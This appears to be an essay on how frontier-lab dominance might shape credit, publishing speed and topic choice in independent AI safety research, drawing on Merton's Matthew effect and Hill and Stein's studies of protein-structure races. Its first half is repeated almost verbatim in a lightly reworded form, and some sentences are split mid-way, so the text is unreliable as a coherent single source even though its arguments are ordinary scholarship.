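# How frontier lab dominance shapes the incentives and agenda of independent AI safety research

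## Who does AI safety research, and how Merton explained credit in science

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Technical researchers test models for dangerous abilities, look for ways to make them honest, or try to explain what happens inside them, which is called interpretability. Other work concerns standards and law. "Alignment" is a narrower term, which Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, uses for the technical problem of keeping a highly capable system's goals and behaviour compatible with human values even under the worst conditions.

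Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are called frontier labs because they train some of the most capable AI models. They also employ many of the researchers who study how such models might fail. They have far more compute (the processing power needed to train, run and study a model) than a university group can hope to get, and they decide who may look inside their models. Journalists and officials tend to notice when these labs publish a safety result.

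A researcher outside the labs therefore often works on the same questions as lab researchers who have more resources and a larger audience. That could affect what she chooses to study, how fast she publishes and how much credit she gets. If enough researchers respond in the same way, it could also narrow the range of questions being studied. Robert K. Merton (1910–2003), an American sociologist at Columbia University, spent decades studying a similar imbalance among university scientists. He wrote about physicists and chemists, but his ideas of priority, multiple discovery and cumulative advantage make concerns about lab dominance specific enough to check.

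### Who counts as independent

Independent safety research is safety research done outside the frontier labs. Universities do some of it, for example at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Nonprofits do a good deal, including Redwood Research and METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own. Startups such as the interpretability company Goodfire and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute also contribute. So do individuals, some on short grants and some between jobs, who run experiments on rented hardware and post the results on a forum.

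These researchers can be independent in some ways and not in others. A tenured professor may take no money from any company but still need a lab's permission, or its free credits, to run experiments on its models. A nonprofit may refuse lab funding but sign an agreement about what it can publish. A startup may count labs among its customers. Someone who works alone on an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, can choose their methods freely but may be hoping for a job at a lab next year. It is therefore better to ask separately who pays, who controls the models and who can delay publication, since these are often different organisations.

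### Recognition as a scientist's only property

Scientists, including very great ones, fight bitterly over who made a discovery first, a fact that historians had found embarrassing. Merton's 1957 paper "Priorities in Scientific Discovery" explains these fights by what a scientist owns. Once she publishes a result, anybody may use it without paying her, and she keeps only other people's acknowledgement that she found it. "Property rights in science become whittled down to just this one", Merton wrote. Hill and Stein (2023) quote this passage at the start of *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, which measures how much scientists lose by coming second. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), Merton described the seeming paradox that a scientist makes a finding her own by giving it away.

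Priority is recognition for having made a discovery public first, and on this account it is roughly what scientists receive in return for their work. To show how much they care about it, Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, offered the rule of thumb that when a biography says its subject had no interest in priority, a dispute over priority usually appears a few pages later. Harvey Cushing described the surgeon William Halsted, one of the founders of the Johns Hopkins medical school, as indifferent to priority. Some twenty pages later, the same book prints a letter in which Halsted claims to have anticipated a rival's work on cocaine as an anaesthetic by five or six years. Halsted also complains that a Viennese surgeon he had taught to use the drug wrote about it in a newspaper without mentioning him.

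Merton attributed this to the conflicting values of science rather than to vanity. Science rewards originality but also teaches humility, and people who have absorbed both lessons behave oddly. They hide their early work for fear that someone will beat them to publication, they quarrel, and they publish too soon to stake a claim. Merton called these "normal responses to a badly integrated institution of science". He found an earlier version of the complaint from 1828, when followers of the French social theorist Saint-Simon lamented that the scientist, haunted by the thought of a competitor in the same field, rushes alone through work that calls for deliberation and help.

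### Why the same discovery happens twice

Fear of being scooped, or beaten to publication by another team working on the same result, makes sense only if someone else could find that result. In "Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery" (1961), Merton argued that someone else nearly always could. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on Merton's thought, quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", even those that seem to have been made only once. His example was the English natural philosopher Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again. Merton reasoned that if a discovery doesn't depend on the particular person who first made it, its explanation must lie at least partly outside that person's mind.

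In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed some 150 cases of multiple discovery. Merton pointed out that the idea of multiple discovery had itself been discovered many times, by Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein, among many others. He wrote that discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem, whether because society needs an answer or because the science has reached that point by its own development.

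One of Merton's more plausible arguments, according to the historian of science Brooke, is that scientists themselves behave as if his thesis were true. They worry about priority because they expect a rival to make the same discovery. On this view, a discovery with only one author is one that others would have made if the author hadn't made it first. But that makes the thesis very hard to refute, since any discovery made by one person can be explained this way. Merton's later qualification is more useful. He noted that we know about the people who solved a problem but usually not about those who worked on it and failed, so we do not know how many competent people it takes to make a solution likely. If enough of them are taken away, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

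This bears on the complaint that a second team working on the same problem is redundant. Merton thought the complaint was right about routine problems but wrong about hard ones, where extra attempts raise the chance that anyone succeeds. A second discovery also helps to confirm the first and gives the finding another chance of being noticed, which matters because scientists have often published results that everyone ignored until someone found them again. Beyond some point, extra effort adds very little. Merton admitted that he could not say where that point lies, and later theorists have tried to locate it with formal models of how researchers divide their work.

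Merton still thought that great scientists make a difference. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), he counted at least 32 multiple discoveries involving the physicist Lord Kelvin, and it took 30 other people to contribute what Kelvin contributed alone. In this view, a genius does the work of many scientists. A large laboratory could be in a similar position, with some outsider able to make each of its findings but no single outsider able to make them all.

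### The Matthew effect and cumulative advantage

If two people can make the same discovery, it matters how others divide the credit. Merton based his account of how they do so largely on interviews that the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman had conducted with Nobel laureates. They told her repeatedly that well-known scientists get too much credit for their work and unknown scientists too little for comparable work. Merton named this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have receive more and those who have not lose even what they have. He thought the laureates were credible because what they said went against their own interest. The effect is clearest when scientists of unequal rank make comparable contributions, either by writing a paper together or by independently making the same discovery.

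In one historical case, the English physicist Lord Rayleigh submitted a manuscript to the British Association for the Advancement of Science, and his name somehow came off it. The committee rejected the paper as the work of a crank. Merton reports that when the members learned who had written it, they found that it had merit after all.

In 1966 the population geneticist Richard Lewontin and the biochemist J. L. Hubby published two papers from a fully shared project back to back in one journal issue, alternating the order of their names. By 1985 other scientists had cited the paper with Hubby's name first about 310 times and the one with Lewontin's name first about 525 times. Lewontin was already well known to the population geneticists who read the papers, and both men attributed the gap to the Matthew effect. They may well have been right, but the papers also differed in content. Hubby's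 described a method and Lewontin's applied it to natural populations, which could have interested those readers more regardless of who wrote it.

Merton's own 1968 paper is another case. It was published under his name alone, but in 1973 he acknowledged that he had drawn so heavily on Zuckerman's interviews that it "should have appeared under joint authorship".

Although the Matthew effect can be unjust, Merton also thought it useful to science, because nobody can read everything. Studies he cites found that any one chemist read about half of one percent of the articles in chemistry journals, and that the author's identity accounted for between 15 and 23 percent of psychologists' choices of what to read. Busy people use famous names to decide what to read, so a good idea may spread sooner if a famous person has it. Merton suggested that one announcement by an eminent scientist might be as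 visible as several independent announcements by unknown ones. Similarly, when a frontier lab takes up an outsider's finding, more people may hear of it, but fewer may remember that it was hers.

Cumulative advantage is a related process that involves resources as well as esteem. Recognition brings money, equipment and good students, which make further good work possible, and that work brings more recognition. Merton's main illustration was six American universities (Harvard, Berkeley, Columbia, Princeton, Caltech and Chicago) that together trained 22 percent of the doctorates in the physical and biological sciences and 69 percent of the doctorates who went on to win Nobel prizes. The leading twelve universities also kept 70 percent of the future laureates they had trained as faculty, compared with 28 percent of their other doctorates. Merton already thought in 1968 that the process mattered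 more as science came to depend on expensive, centralised equipment, because a scientist's standing then determined her "access to the means of scientific production".

Merton warned in 1988 against assuming that this local exponential growth would continue, and wrote that the gaps between haves and have-nots widen only until some opposing process dampens them.

### Do famous scientists simply do better work?

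Most of this evidence doesn't separate the effects of eminence from those of ability. Harvard may produce laureates because it admits the best students, and readers may turn to Kelvin first because Kelvin is usually right. If eminent people do better work, they deserve much of their extra credit, which leaves little for the Matthew effect to explain. Merton knew he had not settled how often the effect operates. He described what was known about favouritism among editors and referees as "anecdote and heavily motivated gossip".

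*Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012), a working paper, separates reputation from quality by studying appointments to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation that gives selected American life scientists a large research budget and a great deal of prestige. The budget may well improve a scientist's later work, but it cannot improve papers she has already published. So if colleagues cite those papers more often after her appointment, the change must be in how they see the papers, or in whether they look at them at all.

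They followed 424 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1984 and 2003, and drew a comparison group from 2,375 others who had won early-career prizes in the same subfields. They tried to match each paper that an appointed scientist had published before the appointment with a paper by someone in the comparison group. The two papers had to come from the same journal and year, have about the same number of authors, list the two scientists in the same author position, and have gathered citations at nearly the same rate up to the appointment. These criteria were strict, and they found matches for only 3,636 of the 7,469 papers.

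Across all the pairs, the appointment made only a small and short-lived difference. Papers that were two or more years old at the time showed no visible gain, but papers published in the year just before the appointment collected 24 more citations over the next ten years than their twins, which averaged 68. That was enough to lift a typical paper from the 72nd percentile to the 81st. Azoulay and colleagues called the effect relatively small but meaningful. They also found that the extra citations did not come from the scientific elite from which the institute draws its selectors, who might have been citing work they had just read as judges.

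Among these recent papers, a scientist's name mattered most when readers had little else by which to judge the work. The gain was about twice as large in less prestigious journals. It was also larger for work in new areas or with sources from several fields, and for scientists who were younger or less eminent when they won.

A cruder comparison in the same study shows how easy it is to overstate the effect. When the three researchers matched scientists on their past record but did not match papers by journal, the papers winners published after their appointment drew about 10 extra citations, or 12 percent. Requiring the same journal removed more than a third of that premium. MIT News' *How the Matthew effect helps some scientific papers gain popularity* gives 12 percent as the overall result of the version published in *Management Science* in 2014, so it is worth checking which comparison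 that number comes from.

The study is a reason not to assume that every well-cited AI safety paper from a lab benefited from the lab's name, because most of the apparent advantage of high-status authors shrank once the comparison was fair. But status did matter when topics were new, quality was uncertain, and there were few trusted journals, and those conditions describe AI safety rather well. A new interpretability result, for example, can be hard to judge from its abstract.

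## Who does AI safety research, and how Merton explained credit in science

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Some researchers do technical work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, looking for ways to make them honest, or trying to explain what happens inside them, which is called interpretability. Other research concerns standards and law. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, uses the narrower term "alignment" for the technical problem of keeping a highly capable system's goals and behaviour compatible with human values even under the worst conditions.

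Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, companies that train some of the most capable AI models. They also employ many of the researchers who study how such models might fail. They have far more compute (the processing power needed to train, run and study a model) than a university group can expect to get, and they decide who may look inside their models. When they publish a safety result, journalists and officials tend to notice.

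A researcher outside the labs therefore often works on the same questions as better-equipped colleagues with a larger audience. That could affect what she chooses to study, how fast she publishes and how much credit she gets. If enough researchers respond in the same way, it could also narrow the range of questions studied. Robert K. Merton (1910–2003), an American sociologist at Columbia University, spent decades studying a similar imbalance among university scientists. He wrote about physicists and chemists, but we can use his ideas of priority, multiple discovery and cumulative advantage to state vague worries about lab dominance as claims that can be checked.

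### Who counts as independent

Independent safety research is safety research done outside the frontier labs. Some of it is done at universities, for example at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Nonprofits do a good deal of it, including Redwood Research and METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own. Startups, such as the interpretability company Goodfire, and government bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, also do safety research. Individuals, some on short grants and some between jobs, run experiments on rented hardware and post the results on a forum.

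Independence is a matter of degree for all of them. A tenured professor may take no money from any company but still need a lab's permission, or its free credits, to run experiments on its models. A nonprofit may refuse lab funding but sign an agreement about what it can publish. A startup may count labs among its customers. Someone who works alone on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download, can choose any method without a lab's approval but may hope to work at a lab later. So it is better to ask separately who funds the research, who controls the models and who can delay publication, since these are often different organisations.

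### Recognition as a scientist's only property

In "Priorities in Scientific Discovery" (1957), Merton explained why scientists, including very great ones, fight bitterly over who came first. Once a scientist publishes a result, he argued, anybody may use it without paying her, and all she keeps is other people's acknowledgement that she found it. "Property rights in science become whittled down to just this one", Merton wrote, in a passage that Hill and Stein quote at the start of *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), which measures how much scientists lose by coming second. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), Merton described this as a seeming paradox in which a scientist makes a finding her own by giving it away.

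Priority is recognition for having made a discovery public first, and on this account it works much like a scientist's wage. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) gave a rule of thumb that when a biography says its subject had no interest in priority, a priority dispute will follow within a few pages. Harvey Cushing described the surgeon William Halsted, one of the founders of the Johns Hopkins medical school, as indifferent to priority. Some twenty pages later, the same book includes a letter in which Halsted claims to have anticipated a rival's work on cocaine as an anaesthetic by five or six years. He also complains that a Viennese surgeon whom he had taught to use the drug wrote about it in a newspaper without mentioning him.

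Merton attributed this to the way science is organized rather than to vanity. Scientists are rewarded for originality but also taught humility, and those who have absorbed both lessons behave oddly. They hide their early work for fear that someone else will get there first, they quarrel, and they publish too soon to stake a claim. Merton called these "normal responses to a badly integrated institution of science". He found the same complaint in 1828 among followers of the French social theorist Saint-Simon, who lamented that scientists, haunted by the thought of a competitor in their field, did hastily and alone work that called for deliberation and help.

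### Why the same discovery happens twice

Researchers dread getting scooped, which happens when another team working on the same result publishes first. The fear makes sense only if someone else could find the same thing. In "Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery" (1961), Merton argued that someone else nearly always could. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on Merton's thought, quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", even those that seem to have happened once. His example was the English natural philosopher Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again. Merton reasoned that if a result doesn't depend on the person who first reached it, individual genius cannot explain it.

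The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed some 150 cases of multiple discovery in 1922. Merton pointed out that many people, including Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein, had independently come upon the idea of multiple discovery itself. He wrote that discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem, whether because society needs an answer or because the science has reached that point by its own development.

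One of Merton's more plausible arguments for this thesis, according to the historian of science Brooke, is that scientists behave as if it were true. They worry about priority because they expect a rival to make the same discovery. On this view, a discovery with only one author would have been a multiple if the author had not got there first. But that makes the thesis very hard to refute, since any singleton can be counted as a multiple that didn't have time to happen. Merton's own qualification is more useful. He noted that we know about the people who solved a problem but usually not about those who worked on it and failed, so we don't know how many competent people it takes to make a solution likely. If enough of them are taken away, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

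Merton thought it useful for more than one team to work on a hard problem, because extra attempts raise the chance that anyone succeeds, though he conceded that a second team might be redundant on routine problems. A second discovery also helps to confirm the first and gives other scientists another chance to notice a finding they may have ignored. Beyond some point, extra effort adds very little. Merton admitted that he could not say where that point lies, and later theorists have tried to locate it with formal models of how researchers divide their work.

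Merton still thought that great scientists make a difference. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), he counted at least 32 multiple discoveries in which the physicist Lord Kelvin had a part, and it took 30 other people to contribute what Kelvin contributed alone. A genius, in this view, is someone who does the work of many scientists. A large laboratory might be in a similar position if some outsider could make each of its findings but no single outsider could make all of them.

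### The Matthew effect and cumulative advantage

Merton studied how scientists are credited for comparable work, drawing largely on interviews that the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman had conducted with Nobel laureates. They told her repeatedly that well-known scientists get too much credit for what they do and unknown ones too little for comparable work. Merton named this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have receive more and those who have not lose even what they have. He considered the laureates good witnesses because they had gained from the effect and had no grievance about it. The effect is clearest when scientists of unequal rank write a paper together or make the same discovery independently, because their contributions are then comparable.

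The English physicist Lord Rayleigh is a clear historical example. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science received one of his manuscripts without his name on it and rejected it as the work of a crank. Merton reports that when the members learned who had written it, they decided it had merit after all.

In 1966 the population geneticist Richard Lewontin and the biochemist J. L. Hubby published two papers from a fully shared project, back to back in one journal issue, and alternated the order of their names. By 1985 other scientists had cited the paper with Hubby's name first about 310 times and the one with Lewontin's name first about 525 times. Lewontin was already well known to the population geneticists who read the papers, and both men attributed the gap to the Matthew effect. They may well have been right, but the papers also differed in content. Hubby's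 described a method and Lewontin's applied it to natural populations, which could have interested those readers more regardless of who wrote it.

Merton inadvertently supplied another case with his own 1968 paper, which came out under his name alone. In 1973 he acknowledged that he had drawn so heavily on Zuckerman's interviews that the paper "should have appeared under joint authorship".

Merton also thought the Matthew effect was useful to science, because nobody can read everything. Studies he cites found that any one chemist read about half of one percent of the articles in chemistry journals, and that the author's identity accounted for between 15 and 23 percent of psychologists' choices of what to read. A good idea may therefore spread sooner if a famous person has it. Merton suggested that one announcement by an eminent scientist might be as visible as several independent announcements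 by unknown ones. Similarly, when a frontier lab takes up an outsider's finding, more people may hear of it, but fewer may remember whose it was.

Cumulative advantage is a related process that involves resources as well as esteem. Recognition brings money, equipment and good students, which make further good work possible, and that work brings more recognition. Merton's main example was six American universities (Harvard, Berkeley, Columbia, Princeton, Caltech and Chicago), which together awarded 22 percent of the doctorates in the physical and biological sciences and 69 percent of the doctorates that went to future Nobel laureates. The leading twelve universities kept 70 percent of the future laureates they had trained, compared with 28 percent of their other doctoral graduates. In 1968 he already thought the process mattered more as science came to depend on expensive, centralised equipment,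 because a scientist's standing affected her "access to the means of scientific production".

Such a process cannot go on forever. Merton warned in 1988 against assuming that exponential growth seen over a limited period will continue. He wrote that the gaps between haves and have-nots widen only until some opposing process dampens them.

### Do famous scientists simply do better work?

Most of this evidence does not separate the effect of eminence from the quality of the work. Harvard may produce laureates because it admits the best students, and readers may turn to Kelvin first because Kelvin is usually right. If eminent people do better work, they deserve much of their extra credit, and the Matthew effect explains less of it. Merton knew that he had not settled how often the effect operates. He wrote that favouritism among editors and referees was still largely a matter of "anecdote and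 heavily motivated gossip".

*Matthew: Effect or Fable?*, a working paper by Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), separates the effect of reputation from that of quality. It uses appointments to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation that gives selected American life scientists a large research budget and great prestige. The budget may well improve a scientist's later work, but it cannot improve papers already in print. So if colleagues start citing her old papers more often than equally good ones after the appointment, they must be seeing the papers differently or be more likely to look at them at all.

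They followed 424 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1984 and 2003, and drew a comparison group from 2,375 others who had won early-career prizes in the same subfields. They tried to match each paper an appointee had published before the appointment with one by a scientist in the comparison group. The two papers had to come from the same journal and year, have about the same number of authors, list the scientist in the same position among them, and have been cited at nearly the same rate up to the appointment. These criteria were strict, and the three researchers found matches for only 3,636 of the 7,469 papers.

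Across all the pairs, the appointment made only a small difference, which faded. Papers that were at least two years old at the time showed no visible gain, but those from the year just before the appointment collected 24 more citations over the next ten years than their twins, which averaged 68. That is enough to lift a paper from the 72nd percentile to the 81st, and Azoulay and colleagues called it relatively small but still meaningful. They also checked whether the extra citations came from the scientific elite that supplies the institute's selectors, who might have been citing work they had just read as judges. Members of that elite cited the winners no more than would be expected from such a small group.

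An author's name mattered most when readers had little else to judge the work by. Among these recent papers, the gain was about twice as large in less prestigious journals. It was also larger for work in new areas or with sources from several fields, and for scientists who were younger or less eminent when they won.

A cruder comparison in the same study can overstate the effect. When the researchers matched scientists on their past record but did not match papers by journal, the winners' papers from after the appointment received about 10 extra citations, or 12 percent. Requiring the same journal removed more than a third of that difference. MIT News' *How the Matthew effect helps some scientific papers gain popularity*, which covers the version published in *Management Science* in 2014, gives 12 percent as the overall result, so it may not be clear which comparison that figure comes from.

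A well-cited lab paper may simply be a good paper, and the advantage of high-status authors shrank considerably once the study made a fair comparison. But status did matter when the topic was new, when quality was hard to judge, and when the work had not appeared in a prestigious journal, and AI safety fits these conditions rather well. The scientists in the comparison group had won prizes too, so the study measures the effect of a much smaller difference in status than the one between a frontier lab and an unknown researcher who posts on a forum. It also deliberately excludes the effect of money and equipment, which may account for more of the labs' advantage than status does.

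### Where AI safety differs from Merton's science

Merton's scientists want recognition and publish to get it. Researchers at frontier labs want it too, but their employers also need revenue, a good reputation among customers and recruits, and favorable regulation. Any of these can be a reason to publish a safety result or to withhold it. A technique that makes a model more reliable can benefit the company even if no outsider ever hears of it, whereas a professor gets credit for a finding only by publishing it. A lab may also publish without caring about being first, for instance to persuade officials that a danger is serious or that it is manageable, and be happy for others to copy the work. Some outsiders may therefore believe they are racing a lab for credit when the lab has little interest in getting there first.

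Publication also works differently. Much safety research appears first on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites, or on a lab's own web pages, and some of it never goes to a journal or conference. Nobody referees a post before it goes up. A researcher can therefore claim priority in an afternoon with a dated post, and there is no committee to reject the work, as one rejected Rayleigh's paper when his name was left off. Readers must decide without an editor's help what is worth their time, and a familiar name is an obvious guide. It is also harder to say what counts as a discovery. If someone posts a promising result from one small model, and a lab publishes a thorough experiment six months later, people can reasonably disagree about who came first.

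Merton valued multiple independent discoveries partly because they confirm a result, and such confirmation would be especially welcome in AI safety. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The evidence is weak because the sample was small and had a single coder. The statistical range for the share of papers citing such a check extends to about 28 percent, but even that would be low.

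Finally, Merton's theory assumes that several people have access to the necessary tools. Other scientists could rediscover what Cavendish had found without his permission or his laboratory, but an outsider who wants to repeat an experiment on the internals of a closed model needs the lab's permission. Merton said that singletons were the cases that needed special explanation, and exclusive access would be one such explanation.

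### Four predictions

With those reservations, Merton's ideas lead to four predictions about researchers outside the labs.

1. Outsiders will rush work that a lab may also be doing, or stay away from it. Merton described the rushing. Avoidance is an extension of his argument, for people who can still choose their topic. Since a prediction that allows both could fit almost anything, it needs a condition: those close to a result should hurry, and those who have not started should look elsewhere.

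2. When a lab and an outsider make equal findings at about the same time, the lab will get more of the credit. Only real multiples can test this, because otherwise the lab's paper may just be better. The Howard Hughes results suggest a modest gap on average and a wider one where quality is hard to judge.

3. Resources will compound. Compute, model access and staff should produce results that attract more of all three, unless something dampens the process, as capable open-weight models or public funding might.

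4. Topics will converge, with separate groups coming to work on the same questions by the same methods. Merton observed that it took a Freud to focus many psychologists on ideas that others had also reached, and a lab may focus attention in the same way. But large language models gave everyone a new object of study at the same moment, and a few philanthropic funders with similar preferences pay for much of the independent work. To count as lab influence, the convergence would have to follow what the labs did, and go further than those two causes would have taken it.

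## Protein structure races: what coming second costs

How much an outside researcher has to fear from a frontier lab depends partly on what she loses if the lab publishes first. In most fields this loss is hard to measure. Two papers on the same question usually differ in method and findings, so it may be unclear whether one beat the other to a result, and a team that loses often drops its project and leaves no record of it. The economists Hill and Stein avoided both problems by studying structural biology, in which researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins.

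A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and that shape largely determines what the protein does. To find the shape, a scientist usually grows the protein into a crystal, fires X-rays at it and fits a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. This can take years. There is only one right answer, so two teams that solve the same protein arrive at much the same structure.

### How two dates reveal a race

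Journals require structural biologists to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, before they publish a paper about it. The archive records the deposit date but keeps the structure hidden until its release, usually two to six months later, around the time the paper comes out. If no paper appears, the archive releases the structure after a year, so the public record also includes structures from teams that gave up after depositing them.

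Hill and Stein counted a race whenever two teams solved the same protein, or a very similar one, and the team whose structure was released second had deposited it before the first was released. The losers had therefore finished their work without seeing the winners' result, and would have been first if the winners had not existed.

In one of these races, a team at Leiden University collected its X-ray data on a protein complex in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But Irvine deposited its structure on 27 March 2013, one week before Leiden. Irvine's structure was released in June and Leiden's in August. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years. Leiden's appeared in the less prominent *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39, although the Leiden team noted that the two structures were essentially identical.

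Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 projects, or about 5 percent of their sample. They excluded near ties, in which the two releases were less than two weeks apart.

Comparing winners with losers is fair only if luck mostly decides who wins. It seems to, although teams from the world's top 50 universities made up 28 percent of winners and 22 percent of losers. The two groups' structures were of about the same technical quality, and when Hill and Stein adjusted for the teams' backgrounds, the estimated loss of citations from coming second shrank only from 24.5 to 20.8 percent.

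### What the losers lost

Winning teams published 88 percent of the time, and losing teams 2.6 percentage points less often. The losers' papers appeared in journals that ranked 0.19 standard deviations lower on the usual measure of impact, and were 20 percent less likely to reach one of the ten leading journals. Over five years they received 21 percent fewer citations. The losing paper got about 44 percent of the pair's combined citations, whereas economists modeling such races had usually assumed that the loser got nothing.

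Most of the citation gap seems to come from which journals publish the papers. When both papers appeared in ranked journals, the losing paper had 16 percent fewer citations, but only 4 percent fewer when Hill and Stein compared papers within the same journal. Leading journals favor novel work and rarely seem to accept a paper after a rival's has come out. Of the losing papers published in journals such as *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, 90 percent were already under review when the winner's structure appeared.

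The length of the delay also mattered. Losing teams that followed within a month had no fewer citations than the winners, while those that followed about eight months later had roughly half as many. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the teams, since a team partly controls how long it takes.

Losing a race also affected scientists' later work. Over the next five years, members of losing teams received 20 percent fewer citations to their other papers. Those who had been publishing for seven years or less received 34 percent fewer, and were 12 percent less likely to publish anything further in the biomedical literature during that time. The estimates over ten years are smaller and too imprecise to show whether the effects last.

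### A well-known name was worth more than winning

Hill and Stein also sorted the teams by reputation, using their past record and institution to predict how many citations their work would attract, and dividing them at the median. When both teams were well known, or neither was, the winner took about 55 percent of the citations. A well-known team that beat a little-known one took 65 percent. A little-known team that beat a well-known one took only 46 percent, less than half, despite having come first. (These are the published figures. The Hill and Stein draft of 2023 had 66 and 47 percent.)

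In these mismatched races, a well-known team got 65 percent if it won and 54 percent if it lost, so coming first raised its share by 11 points. But a well-known winner's share was 19 points higher than a lesser-known winner's. This is an example of the Matthew effect, which Merton thought was clearest in this setting.

Another possible explanation is that well-known teams do better work. Hill and Stein checked two technical measures of the structures and found little difference between the groups. But those measures don't cover the rest of the paper, and a well-known team may also write a more useful account of what its protein does.

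### Teams that lost before they had finished

All of these teams had little left to change when they learned they had lost. Hill and Stein also looked at teams that had collected their X-ray data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival's came out, and so could still change their projects. Compared with teams that lost after depositing, they spent 1.4 years longer on the project and more often put several proteins into one paper. Their titles used "structure" less and words such as "function" and "mechanism" more. They were also more likely to use a technique that starts from a similar known structure, such as the winner's.

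So they widened the project or turned it toward a related question, with help from the winner's result. They still received 28 percent fewer citations than the winners. We should be careful with this comparison because it leaves out teams that quit before depositing anything in the archive.

### Scientists expect much worse

Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just completed a very promising project, and then that a rival had beaten them to publication in *Science*. The 822 who replied greatly overestimated both the risk of being beaten and the harm it would do. The last column covers the real cases most like the imagined one, in which the loser learned early that they had been beaten and one of the papers appeared in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*.

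| | Biologists' average guess | All cases in the archive | Closest cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance that the losing project still gets published | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost, relative to the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |

Only 9 percent of those invited took part, and people who worry about rivals may have been more likely to respond. The archive also shows only rivals who solved nearly the same protein, while a biologist might feel scooped by a paper that overlaps with hers in another way. But it would take a great many such papers to account for the gap between 8 percent and 27. "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not", Hill said in Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025).

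### Why a rival makes it rational to rush

Exaggerated fears can still change how people work. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) model two equally able scientists who may be working on the same project and cannot see each other's progress. Each first decides how much to invest in starting the project, for example by trying to grow a crystal. If she succeeds, she decides how long to work on it before publishing. More time improves the work, but each extra month adds less than the one before. The value of the finished project is its potential (how much the field wants the answer) multiplied by its quality, and whoever publishes first gets the larger reward.

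In the model, a scientist with no rival keeps going until the work is improving no faster than she discounts future rewards. A possible rival gives her a second reason to stop. She will stop earliest if the winner takes most of the credit, if a rival is likely, and if the two probably started at about the same time. Important projects attract more investment and therefore more rivals, so the model perversely implies that scientists will do their hastiest work on the most important problems. Someone who cared only about the knowledge would want them to take as long as a scientist with no rival.

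An illustration with invented numbers may help. Suppose that quality after m months is 1 − e^(−m/6), so that it reaches 63 percent of its maximum after six months and 86 percent after a year. Each month there is a risk h that a rival publishes. The loser gets nothing, and waiting has no other cost. The chance of still being first after m months is e^(−hm), so the expected reward is

e^(−hm) × (1 − e^(−m/6)).

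The expected reward is highest at m = 6·ln(1 + 1/(6h)), when the monthly percentage gain in quality has fallen to h. If h is 0.02, or about 2 percent a month, the best time to publish is after 13.4 months, with quality at 0.89. If h is 0.10, the best time is after 5.9 months, with quality at 0.63. A scientist who faced the higher risk but still took 13.4 months would cut her expected reward by about a third.

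Much of this rush comes from assuming that the loser gets nothing. If the risk stays at 0.10 but the loser gets 41 percent of what the winner gets, as the surveyed biologists expected for citations, the best time to publish becomes 10.8 months and quality rises to 0.84. If the loser gets 79 percent, as the real citation gap implies, the best time is about 28 months and quality is 0.99. The 28 months is not a literal prediction, because the example leaves out every other reason to finish. But the example shows how a scientist who overestimates the penalty for coming second could publish far too early even for her own self-interest.

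### Did important proteins get worse structures?

To test the model, Hill and Stein needed to know which proteins had looked important beforehand, so they predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure from details such as the organism the protein came from and the number of earlier papers about it. The prediction explains only about 18 percent of the variation in citation rank. To measure quality, they combined three technical measures that the archive itself calculates or checks, such as how well the proposed structure fits data that the scientist had set aside for testing it.

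They then compared proteins near the top of the importance ranking (the 90th percentile) with those near the bottom (the 10th). The important ones were about 60 percent more likely to be in a race. Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took 1.8 years from X-ray data to deposit, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. The quality gap also appeared between projects by the same senior scientist, so careless scientists choosing important proteins can't fully explain it.

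Important proteins might be harder to solve. Adjusting for size, a good predictor of difficulty, reduced the quality gap by only a tenth, but size may not capture all of the difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore turned to structural genomics groups, publicly funded consortia tasked with solving many different proteins and making the results available. These scientists cared much less about being first. They published papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for everyone else. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the quality of their work should have dropped just as much on important proteins.

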